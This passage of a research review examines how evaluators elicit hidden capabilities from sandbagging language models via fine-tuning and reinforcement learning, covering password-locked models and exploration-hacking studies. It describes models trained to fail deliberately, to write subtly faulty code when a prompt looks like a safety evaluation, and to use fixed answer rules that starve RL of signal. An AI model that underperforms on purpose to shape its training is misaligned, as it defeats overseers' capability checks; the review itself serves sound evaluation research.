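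Greenblatt and colleagues think the difference on critiques arose because the strong policy had learned partly from preferences between its own attempts, which worked better than SFT on the references. Its critiques were therefore ones this model could produce. The way the team made the references may also have mattered. GPT-4 took a working program, added a bug and then explained it, so it already knew where the bug was, whereas the locked model had to find it from the code alone. Explanations written with that knowledge may be hard to imitate without it, although the team did not test this.

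A hypothetical example shows why the style of a demonstration matters in SFT. Suppose a demonstration is written in the style the model uses when it answers well. The model gives each token a probability of 0.3 when it is answering badly and 0.6 when it is answering well, so changing from bad to good answering cuts the loss per token from 1.20 to 0.51. If an equally correct demonstration is in an unfamiliar style, and the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.11, the same change cuts the loss only from 2.30 to 2.21. The model can lower its loss much further by learning the unfamiliar wording, which it can do without answering any better.

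Evidence for this also comes from ordinary models with no lock. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the human-written solutions to MATH, and separately on a larger language model's solutions to the same kind of problem. With human solutions, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% on the test and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19%, no better than the original models did with four worked examples in the prompt. With model-written solutions, both reached 23%. For Gemma-2-2B, even model-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked better than correct human ones.

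To test whether model-written solutions help because of their style or because they are better explanations, the team had a language model paraphrase the human solutions. Training on the paraphrases improved performance, which suggests that style matters. Correctness also mattered in a harder puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 34% to 38% after training on solutions with correct answers and 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

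*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that already reason at length. These models learned more from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed in notation, level of abstraction and size of step, so a model trained on it had to adapt to a new style while improving at the task.

An evaluator cannot simply apply this method to a suspected sandbagger, because the model's default answers are the bad ones. Only researchers who had built the lock also had access to the strong policy's critiques. Paraphrasing expert answers into the model's style takes little effort and seems worth trying, but the evidence for it comes from models that were not hiding capabilities.

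### Reasoning that people can't write

The mismatch is worse for reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens before they answer. People rarely write down their thinking in such detail. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests to do so for 50 problems. They used these solutions to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that does not reason at length by default. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the same problems. They tested the resulting models on 256 recent contest problems.

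| What Qwen2.5-32B learned from | Number of solutions | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces with correct answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| QwQ traces with wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% |
| QwQ traces without phrases such as "but wait" | 50 | 3,279 | 18.7% |
| Correct solutions from a model that does not reason at length | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% |
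| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Human solutions, fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| No training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.4% |

An evaluator who trained the model only on the human solutions would have measured less than a third of the performance it reached after training on 50 QwQ traces. The team argues that 50 examples are too few to teach the model much new mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from ability it already had. Training on about a hundred times as many solutions from the model that does not reason at length did not match this result, even though all of those solutions had the correct answer.

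The volunteers revised their written reasoning carefully, but accuracy did not improve. They first wrote out their thinking in detail, then reorganised it into labelled stages with false starts, then added simple special cases. For the fourth version, they tried to put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because people usually write up a solution after finding it and state conclusions too early.

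Du and colleagues suspect that the mix of authors made the style too inconsistent to learn from 50 examples. Editing the solutions with a language model helped, which fits that explanation, but it also cut them to less than half their length. The results from QwQ solutions with wrong answers, or without phrases like "but wait", show that the model needs neither correct answers nor those phrases. The team could not say exactly what the human solutions lacked, and it tested those solutions on only one base model. More solutions from a single author might do better.

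Evaluators cannot easily pick out useful traces by reading them. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and algorithm-generated traces that were verifiably correct. The DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the best results in three of four models, yet people rated them the least interpretable.

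One workaround is to let the model write its own reasoning and train it only on the final answer. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tried this on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using answers from a different model. The training made gpt-oss-20b worse because the answers often did not follow from its reasoning. In one case, it planned to solve a coding problem with a table of prime factors, but the supplied program used a different method. Performance fell further when the model reasoned for longer, which made its plans more detailed and the contradictions with the answers sharper. Performance held up when the researchers removed the examples in which plan and answer disagreed.

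Another option is to correct the model's reasoning only where it goes wrong. Redwood Research proposes that people edit parts of a model's own attempt, because writing a whole trace seems very hard, though it is unclear how good the human examples would need to be. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a second model finds the error in a sampled trace and rewrites only that passage, leaving the rest in the model's own style. That method is meant to make models follow instructions about how to reason, so it has not yet been shown to work against sandbagging. It would also be laborious if the model's whole attempt were a pretence, because there might be little worth keeping.

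### When nobody can demonstrate the task

Even 50 contest problems took the volunteers several rounds of writing. A dangerous task might take an expert days, and more than a handful of examples may be too expensive. On other tasks, the model may be better than any human, so no expert can demonstrate its best performance.

When demonstrations are weak, SFT can't establish the model's ceiling. Suppose the best human demonstrators score 30% on a task and the model scores 35% after training on their answers. If training recovered half of the gap between the demonstrators and the model's true ability, that ability is 40%. If it recovered a tenth, the true ability is 80%. An evaluator who has only the two scores can't tell which is right. Burns and colleagues found both proportions, on different tasks, but they could calculate them only because they had the correct answers and could use them to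 measure the ceiling.

Even those experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues note that their models had read a lot of human-level work during their original training, so human-level answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. Skill beyond the human level might be harder to bring out. Future models will also know in detail how people behave, which would make it easier for them to imitate a human demonstrator, including the demonstrator's errors. The locked models that started with a middling policy showed this on a small scale, since they settled at the demonstrator's level faster.

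People can sometimes create a demonstration of something they could not have found themselves. Redwood Research suggests planting flaws in work and training a model to point them out, since whoever planted a flaw can describe it exactly. This works only for flaws that people can think of. A model that can confidently classify a flaw as one no human would have noticed could omit it and still match every demonstration. If the model did point out the flaw, the people running the test might well recognise the criticism as correct, so they could reward it with reinforcement learning, but they could not write the demonstration themselves.

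## Eliciting with rewards alone

An evaluator who can grade answers but not write them can still fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning (RL). In 2024 experiments, RL worked well on some password-locked models and poorly on others, depending mostly on how often the locked model happened to answer correctly.

### One round of training

Expert iteration is the simplest RL method in common use. Greenblatt and colleagues ran it on their locked models in rounds. In each round, the current model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and a grader gave 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each incorrect one. The team kept the 64 highest-scoring answers, breaking ties at random, and trained the model on them as if they were demonstrations. The updated model wrote the answers for the next round.

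Since the team kept one answer in ten, the share of correct answers in the training set could be up to ten times the share in the model's own output. A model that is right 5% of the time produces about 32 correct answers in a round, which make up half of its training set. At 1% it produces about 6, and the other 58 are random wrong answers. At 0.01%, only about one round in 16 includes a correct answer, and in the rest the model trains only on its own wrong answers.

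Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same problem, a better one (*y*⁺) and a worse one (*y*⁻), and it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(*y*⁺) ÷ *p*ref(*y*⁺) ) − log( *p*(*y*⁻) ÷ *p*ref(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the current model assigns to an answer, and *p*ref is the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it. σ(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. When training starts from the reference model, the bracket is initially zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

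In each round of iterated DPO, the locked model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the team dropped every pair with equal scores. After one pass through the remaining pairs, the trained model became the new reference and wrote the next round's answers. If the success rate is *p*, a pair has a 2*p*(1 − *p*) chance of containing one right and one wrong answer. That gives about 22 useful pairs per round at a success rate of 1%, and about one pair every four or five rounds at 0.01%. The team also tried plain DPO, in which the original locked model writes all the answers, so a model that improves during training never learns from its own better attempts.

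Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, has since become a standard way to train reasoning models. Greenblatt and colleagues did not use it, but an evaluator today probably would. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and a grader scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

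advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Implementations often make several updates from one batch of answers, so they limit how much each answer's probability can change. The objective in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) does this with the ratio ρ, an answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For an answer with advantage *A*, the objective is the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. Many versions also add a KL term, which penalizes drifting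 from a reference model.

If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct answer's advantage is then (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about 3.87, and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If eight of the 16 are correct, the advantages are only +1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

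If all 16 answers are wrong, or all are correct, every reward equals the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting every advantage in such a group to zero, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, only on such groups, using 190 MATH problems that the model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training did little more than hold the model near its starting point. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that a lack of variety in a model's answers has the same effect. For example, if a model writes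 the same answer 16 times, all 16 get the same reward.

### How rare a success can be

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. An evaluator who trains on 1,000 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, pays for 16,000 attempts per step and can expect the following:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a success, out of 1,000 |
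|---|---|
| 10% | 815 |
| 1% | 149 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 |
| One in ten million | 0.0016, or one group in about 625 steps |

At a 1% success rate, the model learns from about 149 problems in every step, which is plenty. At 0.01%, it learns from one or two, and the other 998 groups of attempts take just as much compute to generate. Getting back to 149 useful problems per step would take about 1,600 attempts per problem instead of 16. At one in ten million, a run of 1,000 steps would probably produce one or two successes in total.

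Once a model starts to improve, training tends to speed up, because each gain in the success rate produces more groups of attempts to learn from. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 attempts per group, 18.5% of groups are entirely wrong at a success rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20%, and 0.33% at 30%. A model that starts with occasional successes can therefore improve slowly at first and then quickly, and an evaluator who stops training during the slow part will underestimate the model's capabilities.

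The table assumes that every problem is equally hard, which makes it optimistic for a given average success rate. A 1% average could also come from 10 problems that the model always solves and 990 it never solves. No group would then contain both a success and a failure, so the model would learn nothing from GRPO. An evaluator should therefore check how successes are spread across the problems as well as the average.

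Groups without a signal are common even when RL works. According to *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, which left the model effectively frozen. *COPO* (2025) notes that small language models fail every attempt on most problems. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters out groups with uniform scores and samples others in their place, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) explains. More groups in each update then carry a signal, but this cannot produce a success on a problem that the model never solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests giving harder problems more weight. Throughout training, the model produced at least one correct attempt on a larger share of problems than it did with GRPO, but problems with no correct attempt still contributed nothing.

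A shortage of successes doesn't explain every problem that a model fails to learn. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), with groups of eight attempts, problems on which the model improved slowly contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. But all 156 slow problems provided a signal in at least one of the five runs, and about 22% contributed at least as often as the average problem that the model did learn. The successes on that 22% may have contained little worth learning, but the experiment could not check this because nobody had stored the answers.

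### Why a demonstration pushes harder

The two push strengths given earlier, 1 − *p* for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and *p*(1 − *p*) for basic RL, follow from a simple case in which a model chooses between one good and one bad answer. Let *p* be the probability of the good answer and *z* its logit, which training adjusts, so that *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). As *z* increases, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*).

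SFT on the good answer raises log *p*. The slope of log *p* with respect to *p* is 1 ÷ *p*, so its slope with respect to *z* is

(1 ÷ *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

RL raises the expected reward. If the good answer earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, the expected reward is *p*, and its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.0001, the SFT push is 0.9999 and the average RL push is about 0.0001, which is 10,000 times smaller.

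GRPO narrows this gap somewhat because dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a larger advantage. At such a low success rate, almost every group with a success has exactly one, and that success has an advantage of 3.87 instead of 1. This reduces the factor from 10,000 to about 2,600, but the model still has to sample a success before GRPO can reinforce it.

The gap also shrinks as training raises *p*. If *z* moves at a speed equal to the push, SFT takes about 10 units of time to bring *p* from 0.0001 to 0.5, and basic RL takes about 10,000. Nearly all of RL's time passes while *p* is still tiny. Starting from *p* = 0.1, SFT takes about 3 units and RL about 13, so a model that is already right one time in ten loses little by training without demonstrations.

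The same comparison holds for long answers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives both updates for models that produce an answer token by token. SFT takes a step toward the correct answer. Basic RL takes a step toward the answer the model sampled, multiplied by its reward, so a correct sample produces the same kind of step as SFT and an incorrect one produces none. If RL kept sampling on each problem until it found the correct answer, the two methods would be the same, except that a demonstration saves the evaluator from having to search.

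This arithmetic treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a success on one problem can raise the chance of success on others. Similarly, one demonstration often unlocked a whole task in the SFT experiments. RL on a locked model could therefore do much better than the calculation suggests, if it finds some successes to begin with.

### Rewards on the password-locked models

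In their 2024 experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of expert iteration, using 32,000 graded answers, and 12 rounds of iterated DPO, using 26,400. Without the password, the locked models imitated Pythia-1B.

On code and code critiques, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance. They did worse on MATH because Pythia-1B is very bad at these problems, so a model that imitates it seldom produces a correct solution to reinforce. In general, starting from a model that imitated a weaker one slowed learning and sometimes prevented it.

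As an extreme case, the team locked models so that, without the password, they picked tokens from a fixed random distribution, whatever the problem. The models still did well with the password, but without it they produced gibberish, so RL had no good behaviour to reinforce. Unexpectedly, one of them scored above chance after the first round of DPO. The team suspects this is related to another odd effect, in which training on a few weak answers slightly unlocks a model.

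The failures show that RL can miss an ability the model has, since the password still elicits it. SFT with good demonstrations had raised MATH scores to nearly the password level. An evaluator with only a grader could have reported a much lower ability on MATH than one who also had a few worked solutions.

The successes are harder to interpret. Pythia-1B had learned from the strong policy's answers, so the locked model's poor answers were imitations of good ones, and some were correct. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models with hidden abilities might not explore enough to produce even this many correct answers for RL to reinforce. A model that answered in a completely different way could resemble the random case more than the code case.

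The choice of algorithm adds some uncertainty too. The team also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used RL algorithm, but had difficulty getting it to work. They do not report what went wrong, so this is weak evidence about PPO itself, though it suggests that an evaluator needs some skill with RL to get a trustworthy result. DPO was sensitive to its learning rate in ways the team could not easily predict. They ran it at three rates and used the one with the best average performance. An evaluator would need to plan for several runs to do the same.

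RL's successes seem unlikely to depend on the odd way weak answers can loosen the lock, because RL also worked quickly in some settings where this effect was absent. They also seem unlikely to depend on the lock being a literal password, because RL worked about as well on models whose lock depended on the problem's language and notation.

The team also tried continuous rewards, which can separate two wrong answers and so might help when successes are scarce. They sped up training somewhat but did not change the overall results. The team used DPO and weighted each pair by the gap between its two scores. For critiques, the score was the similarity to the reference explanation. For code, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each solution from 1 to 5. Performance on code eventually got worse because the highest-rated solutions were not always correct. The team did not try continuous rewards on MATH, where successes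 were scarcest and partial credit might have helped most.

### What the starting model has to supply

Theorists call the chance that a model already gives good answers its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the starting model, before RL, with the best model that training could reach. For every answer, they divide the best model's probability of giving it by the starting model's, and they take the largest ratio, so a higher number means worse coverage. If the best model always gives one answer and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is 10,000.

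They prove that no algorithm in their framework can succeed with far fewer samples from the model than this ratio, unless training penalises departures from the starting model so strongly that the target stays close to it. The framework covers any method that works by drawing samples, including methods that deliberately seek out unusual answers. The proof uses a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, so it does not give a number for a real system, but the dependence on coverage is the same as in the table of groups.

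Better exploration can reduce the number of answers that need grading. XPO, an earlier algorithm that adds a bonus for exploration, needs few graded answers in this setting even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. A simple online form of DPO, which samples pairs from the current model without seeking novelty, needs about as many graded answers as the coverage ratio. When human experts do the grading, this difference could determine whether RL is affordable. When a computer grades answers by running test cases, generating the answers may take more computation than grading them, and the lower bound on that computation applies to any algorithm.

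Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a similar conclusion for answers of many tokens. If the starting model answers a problem correctly with probability α, RL needs a number of graded attempts roughly proportional to 1/α. That is manageable when α is 1%. But if the model does no better than guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. With 10 options for each token and an answer of 20 tokens, a random guess has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. In the worst case, no method that grades only finished answers can succeed with far fewer attempts than random guessing.

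Scores for partial answers would make the search far shorter. If a grader could confirm each token before the model moved on, the model would need at most about 10 tries per token, or 200 in total. In the theory, however, this grader checks every token against the one correct answer, so someone with such a grader practically has a demonstration already. Graders of real reasoning steps are less exact, and evaluators may not have one for a task that no expert can do.

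In this analysis, the result of RL depends on the hardest problems in the test rather than the average one. To bring a model's error rate below 10%, for example, RL depends on how likely the starting model was to solve the hardest tenth of the problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated these probabilities on 500 MATH problems for Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after its post-training. The post-trained version did better across most of the difficulty range, but both versions had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. These estimates cover only one model, and a finite number of samples cannot distinguish zero from a very small rate. Whether RL ever creates an ability the starting model lacked is a separate dispute.

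A model that starts with good coverage can also lose it during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the starting model gives a best answer at least once in six attempts on average. Basic RL drives the probability of that answer close to zero before it recovers, and the recovery can take exponentially many steps. The average reward rises the whole time, so the problem isn't visible in the reward curve until the curve flattens. They call this coverage collapse. It occurs even when the algorithm uses the exact gradient, so sampling error is not the cause.

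A small invented example shows how reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer. A model gives the best answer 15% of the time, for a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 70% of the time, for 0.9, and a bad answer 15% of the time, for 0. The average reward is 0.78. Basic RL pushes each answer's logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push on the logit |
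|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.15 | 1 | +0.033 |
| Mediocre | 0.70 | 0.9 | +0.084 |
| Bad | 0.15 | 0 | −0.117 |

The mediocre answer gets the largest upward push because the model gives it so often. An answer gains probability only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which is 0.046 here. The best answer's push is smaller, so its probability falls while the average reward rises.

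With pass-or-fail rewards on a single problem, exact updates cannot cause this, because the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. Partial credit creates the risk, so an evaluator who switches to finer scores because successes are too rare may train the model toward decent answers and away from the best ones. The decline that Greenblatt and colleagues saw on code also followed a change to finer scores, but it had a different cause, since their rating was an imperfect guide to correctness.

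Penalising drift from the original model does not prevent coverage collapse. The model can improve much only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty takes effect only after coverage has collapsed. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the reference to the most recent model helps, because each stage can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. They prove this for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, among other algorithms. Iterated DPO in the 2024 experiments also replaced its reference after every round, but these proofs do not cover DPO.

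### When every reward is zero

Several newer RL methods are designed to learn from failed attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether these methods work when the model never succeeds. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. The task requires no outside knowledge, and a program can generate problems at any difficulty.

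They compared a basic method with three that were meant to cope better with rare rewards:

| Method | How it scores attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation | Every reward was zero, so there was no signal |
| VinePPO | Credits each step by how much it changes the success rate of attempts that continue from there | No continuation ever succeeded, so no step earned credit |
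| Progress rewards | Credits each step in a similar way, but a second model writes the continuations | Steps earned credit, but the model often fell into repeating words |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards getting at least one correct answer in several attempts | Large pushes away from failures made the text repetitive, and a stronger penalty on drift stabilised it without any learning |

All four ended with a success rate of zero on new problems. The failure of progress rewards is the most surprising because that method did have a signal. The second model could solve the task 65% of the time in one version and 85% in another, and about half or more of the steps earned some credit. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the second model was too different from the one in training, so steps that helped one did little to help the other.

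Poor implementation is a possible explanation, since the researchers had to write their own code for several of the methods. They made some effort to rule this out by varying the settings and training the two slowest methods about five times longer. All four methods also learned an easier version of the task, with three branches of three nodes, on which the model started at a success rate of about 20%. This fits the theory well, because methods that differ in how they use successes behave almost the same when there are none.

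The model could still learn the hard task. When Prakash and Buvanesh added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data, which the model could sometimes solve, training with plain Dr. GRPO eventually enabled it to solve the large graphs as well. The zero after the first set of runs was therefore due to the training data rather than a limit on what the model could learn. Prakash and Buvanesh studied only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and they leave open whether the same holds for mathematics or code.

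RL may still work even if an evaluator sees no successes before training. If a model fails all 1,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 47 groups in 1,000 would contain a success, which is enough for GRPO to start learning. Running the training for a few steps is a better test than a small sample of answers.

During the run, the evaluator can track the proportion of problems on which the model's attempts get different scores, a measure that *SCOPE-RL* defines formally. If this proportion stays near zero and the model's score stays flat, RL had nothing to reinforce, and the score is almost no evidence about what the model can do. The model may be unable to do the task, may never have tried the right approach, or may be avoiding good answers on purpose, as Jang and colleagues trained some models to do.

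## Models that avoid trying the good behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries. The small model that failed every star-shaped graph had not yet learned how to solve them, but a model that did know how could also score zero every time by failing on purpose to influence its training, which is called exploration hacking. Researchers had discussed this idea for years but had run hardly any experiments on current language models. Two studies from 2025 and 2026, by largely the same team, showed that a model trained to avoid success can resist RL that improves an ordinary model.

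### Avoidance, inability and habit

Jang and colleagues, who published the larger study in April 2026, define exploration hacking by two conditions, systematic under-sampling and latent capability. Systematic under-sampling means that, on a sizeable part of the training problems, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce, so the updates seldom include it. Latent capability means that the model could produce this behaviour. A model meets this second condition if it succeeds when someone rewords the problem without changing its meaning, or after a small change to its weights.

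Models also under-sample good behaviour when they lack the ability or have poor habits. For example, a model might always answer large multiplications immediately and get them wrong, though it would get them right if prompted to write out the steps.

| | Successes during RL | Does a similar prompt or a small change to the weights bring success? | Why the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inability | Almost none | No | It cannot do the task |
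| Ordinary poor exploration | Almost none | Often | It keeps using a poor method |
| Exploration hacking | Almost none | Yes | It avoids success in order to influence training |

However, the two formal conditions do not cover purpose. The multiplication model and the 2024 models that produced gibberish without a password meet both conditions, though none of them has a strategy. To establish purpose, researchers need other evidence, usually the model's written reasoning. The condition about weights is also imprecise, because Jang and colleagues do not say how small the change must be, and a large enough change could teach the model a skill it never had. They describe their tests of latent capability as heuristics and invite better ones.

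Exploration hacking can occur even when a model's score improves. The model could improve a little and stop below the score that would lead a developer to add safeguards. It could also earn full reward while trying only the successful answers that preserve some behaviour it favours. Jang and colleagues describe these partial forms, but their experiments concern models that learned to avoid success altogether.

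### A fixed rule held out better than deliberate mistakes

In *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (2025), Braun, Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, to fail on purpose. They tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. They trained one version to pick any wrong answer and another to always pick the shortest option. They then ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on both versions, rewarding correct answers.

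RL quickly elicited the wrong-answer version, whose accuracy rose above 50%. The shortest-answer version stayed at about 25%, the score for guessing. When the team raised the number of attempts per question from four to eight, training went faster, but RL elicited the shortest-answer version in only one run, after about 500 steps.

Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model's attempts vary. A model that follows a fixed rule gives the same answer on every attempt, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. In their results, the shortest-answer version resisted training better even when it followed its rule only 80% of the time, while the wrong-answer version followed its rule 95% of the time.

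Variety may be only part of the explanation. If a model picks the shortest option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, about 33% of its groups of four attempts would be mixed, containing both right and wrong answers. For a model that answers wrongly 95% of the time, the figure is only 19%, so RL should have had fewer mixed groups to learn from. Jang and colleagues report that the wrong-answer version started at 25% accuracy, which would reverse the comparison because 68% of its groups would then be mixed. But a model that reliably answers wrongly should start far below 25%.

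The behaviour that a success reinforces may also matter. To avoid the right answer reliably, a model has to work it out first, so when it slips and gives that answer, the reward reinforces using its knowledge. The version that picks the shortest answer does not need its knowledge. Its rule is right about 25% of the time, as is a random choice among the other three options, so the rewards do not consistently favour abandoning the rule. Braun and colleagues suggest something similar when they contrast simple rules with strategies that depend on recognising the correct answer.

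The team also used KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast, correct programs for graphics processors. They trained the model to write programs that compile and often run but give wrong results. Its performance stayed well below the original model's for over 500 steps of RL, while a model that was only prompted to fail recovered within 100 steps.

The two studies differ on whether programming tasks make avoidance easier. Braun and colleagues found avoidance easier on KernelBench than on multiple-choice questions, since a program seldom works by accident. Jang and colleagues conclude that avoidance is harder on programming tasks, because attempts that pass different tests earn different rewards. Both effects are plausible, and separating them would require scoring the same task with and without partial credit.

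### Failing only when a prompt looks like a test

In their main experiments, Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to fail on only some prompts, so that they could use its score on the others to measure what it could still do. A password serves the same purpose.

The coding experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with several tests each. A more capable model wrote good programs for ordinary prompts and subtly faulty ones for prompts that contained a trigger, a sign of a safety evaluation. Qwen3-14B learned to imitate both. It then passed about 65% of test cases without the trigger, the same as before this training, and about 20% with it.

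The team ran GRPO on two versions of this model. The weakly locked version, taken from early in the locking, reached two to three times its initial score on triggered prompts. The strongly locked version had more than four times as much locking, and its score stayed flat throughout training. On new problems it improved slightly, by about as many points as it gained on ordinary prompts. The strong lock also held under three other combinations of training settings. Both versions came from the same original model and were trained on the same task with the same RL, so the amount of locking determined whether RL worked.

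RL recovered much more performance when the model had only been prompted to do badly. The original model solved about 50% of problems when it was trying, but only 5% to 11% when a prompt with up to three examples told it to write faulty code. After 150 steps of RL, it solved 17% to 21%, a recovered share of 20% to 27%, and the scores were still rising. The solve rates count only problems solved outright, so they are lower than the test-case percentages.

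In a biology experiment, the models answered WMDP-Bio questions using a simulated web search tool. When a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation, the locked model made uselessly broad searches, such as "biology studies" for a question about a particular virus. RL improved the original model's accuracy on all questions and the locked model's accuracy on untagged ones. On tagged questions, the locked model's accuracy fell, even though RL rewarded accuracy.

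The design of the reward may have contributed to this fall. Part of the reward was for using the search tool, and the locked model searched more as training went on, so it may have earned that part with useless searches. An evaluator who rewards signs of effort as well as results could reinforce a pretence in the same way.

Other checks also suggest that the coding model was hiding an ability. Adding moderate random noise to its weights temporarily raised its score on triggered prompts but only lowered its score on ordinary ones. A separate language model that read only the programs and their short justifications could tell the coding model from smaller models that were not failing on purpose. The coding model also stated in its private reasoning that it would underperform, which a more careful model might not do. The noise test was less clear for the biology model, whose score on tagged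 questions never improved and collapsed sooner than its score on untagged ones.

### What demonstrations recovered from the same models

Jang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the locked models. The coding experiment compares the two methods most directly, because SFT and RL started from the same locked versions and used the same pool of problems. For the demonstrations, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, attempted the problems with and without the trigger, and the team kept the better half of its solutions, about 5,000.

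SFT brought both coding models up to the level they reached without the trigger. This took about 80 training steps for the weakly locked model and about 100 for the strongly locked one, on which RL had failed. Performance on ordinary prompts stayed stable throughout.

At 256 solutions per step, 100 steps amount to about five passes through the demonstrations. This is far more data than in 2024, when a single demonstration was often enough, but the team only wanted to confirm that SFT worked and did not look for the smallest set that would do so.

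It is a little surprising that such a small teacher worked, since demonstrations from Llama-7B had left the 2024 models well short of their password level. Qwen3-4B may have worked better because the team discarded its worse solutions. It also reasons in much the same way as Qwen3-14B, so the locked model had little new style to learn.

The biology result looks just as strong at first. After 10 steps of SFT on examples of good tool use, the locked model correctly answered 98.0% of tagged WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions with the simulated search tool, up from 80.0%. This matched the original model's score after RL.

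But the locked model already scored 80% on tagged questions, where guessing would score 25%, so little of its ability was hidden. In the noise experiment, before any noise was added, its accuracy on untagged questions was also about 80%. The tag therefore seems to have barely lowered its accuracy on this measure, and much of the 18-point gain may have come from learning to search well. A recovered share would be meaningless here because the gap between the locked and untagged levels is close to zero. SFT achieved something on tagged questions that RL did not, but this is weak evidence that SFT uncovered hidden knowledge. On a separate virology test, SFT returned the locked model to the original model's level within 60 steps.

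SFT also had good demonstrations to train on, which a real evaluator might lack. Qwen3-4B was fairly good at the coding tasks and ignored the trigger, so the team had good solutions even for triggered prompts. Jang and colleagues point out that a teacher with a pass rate of around 5% would have supplied far fewer. In a summary of the study, they add that for the most advanced abilities, good demonstrations are what evaluators hope RL will find.

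### Why RL mostly worked in 2024

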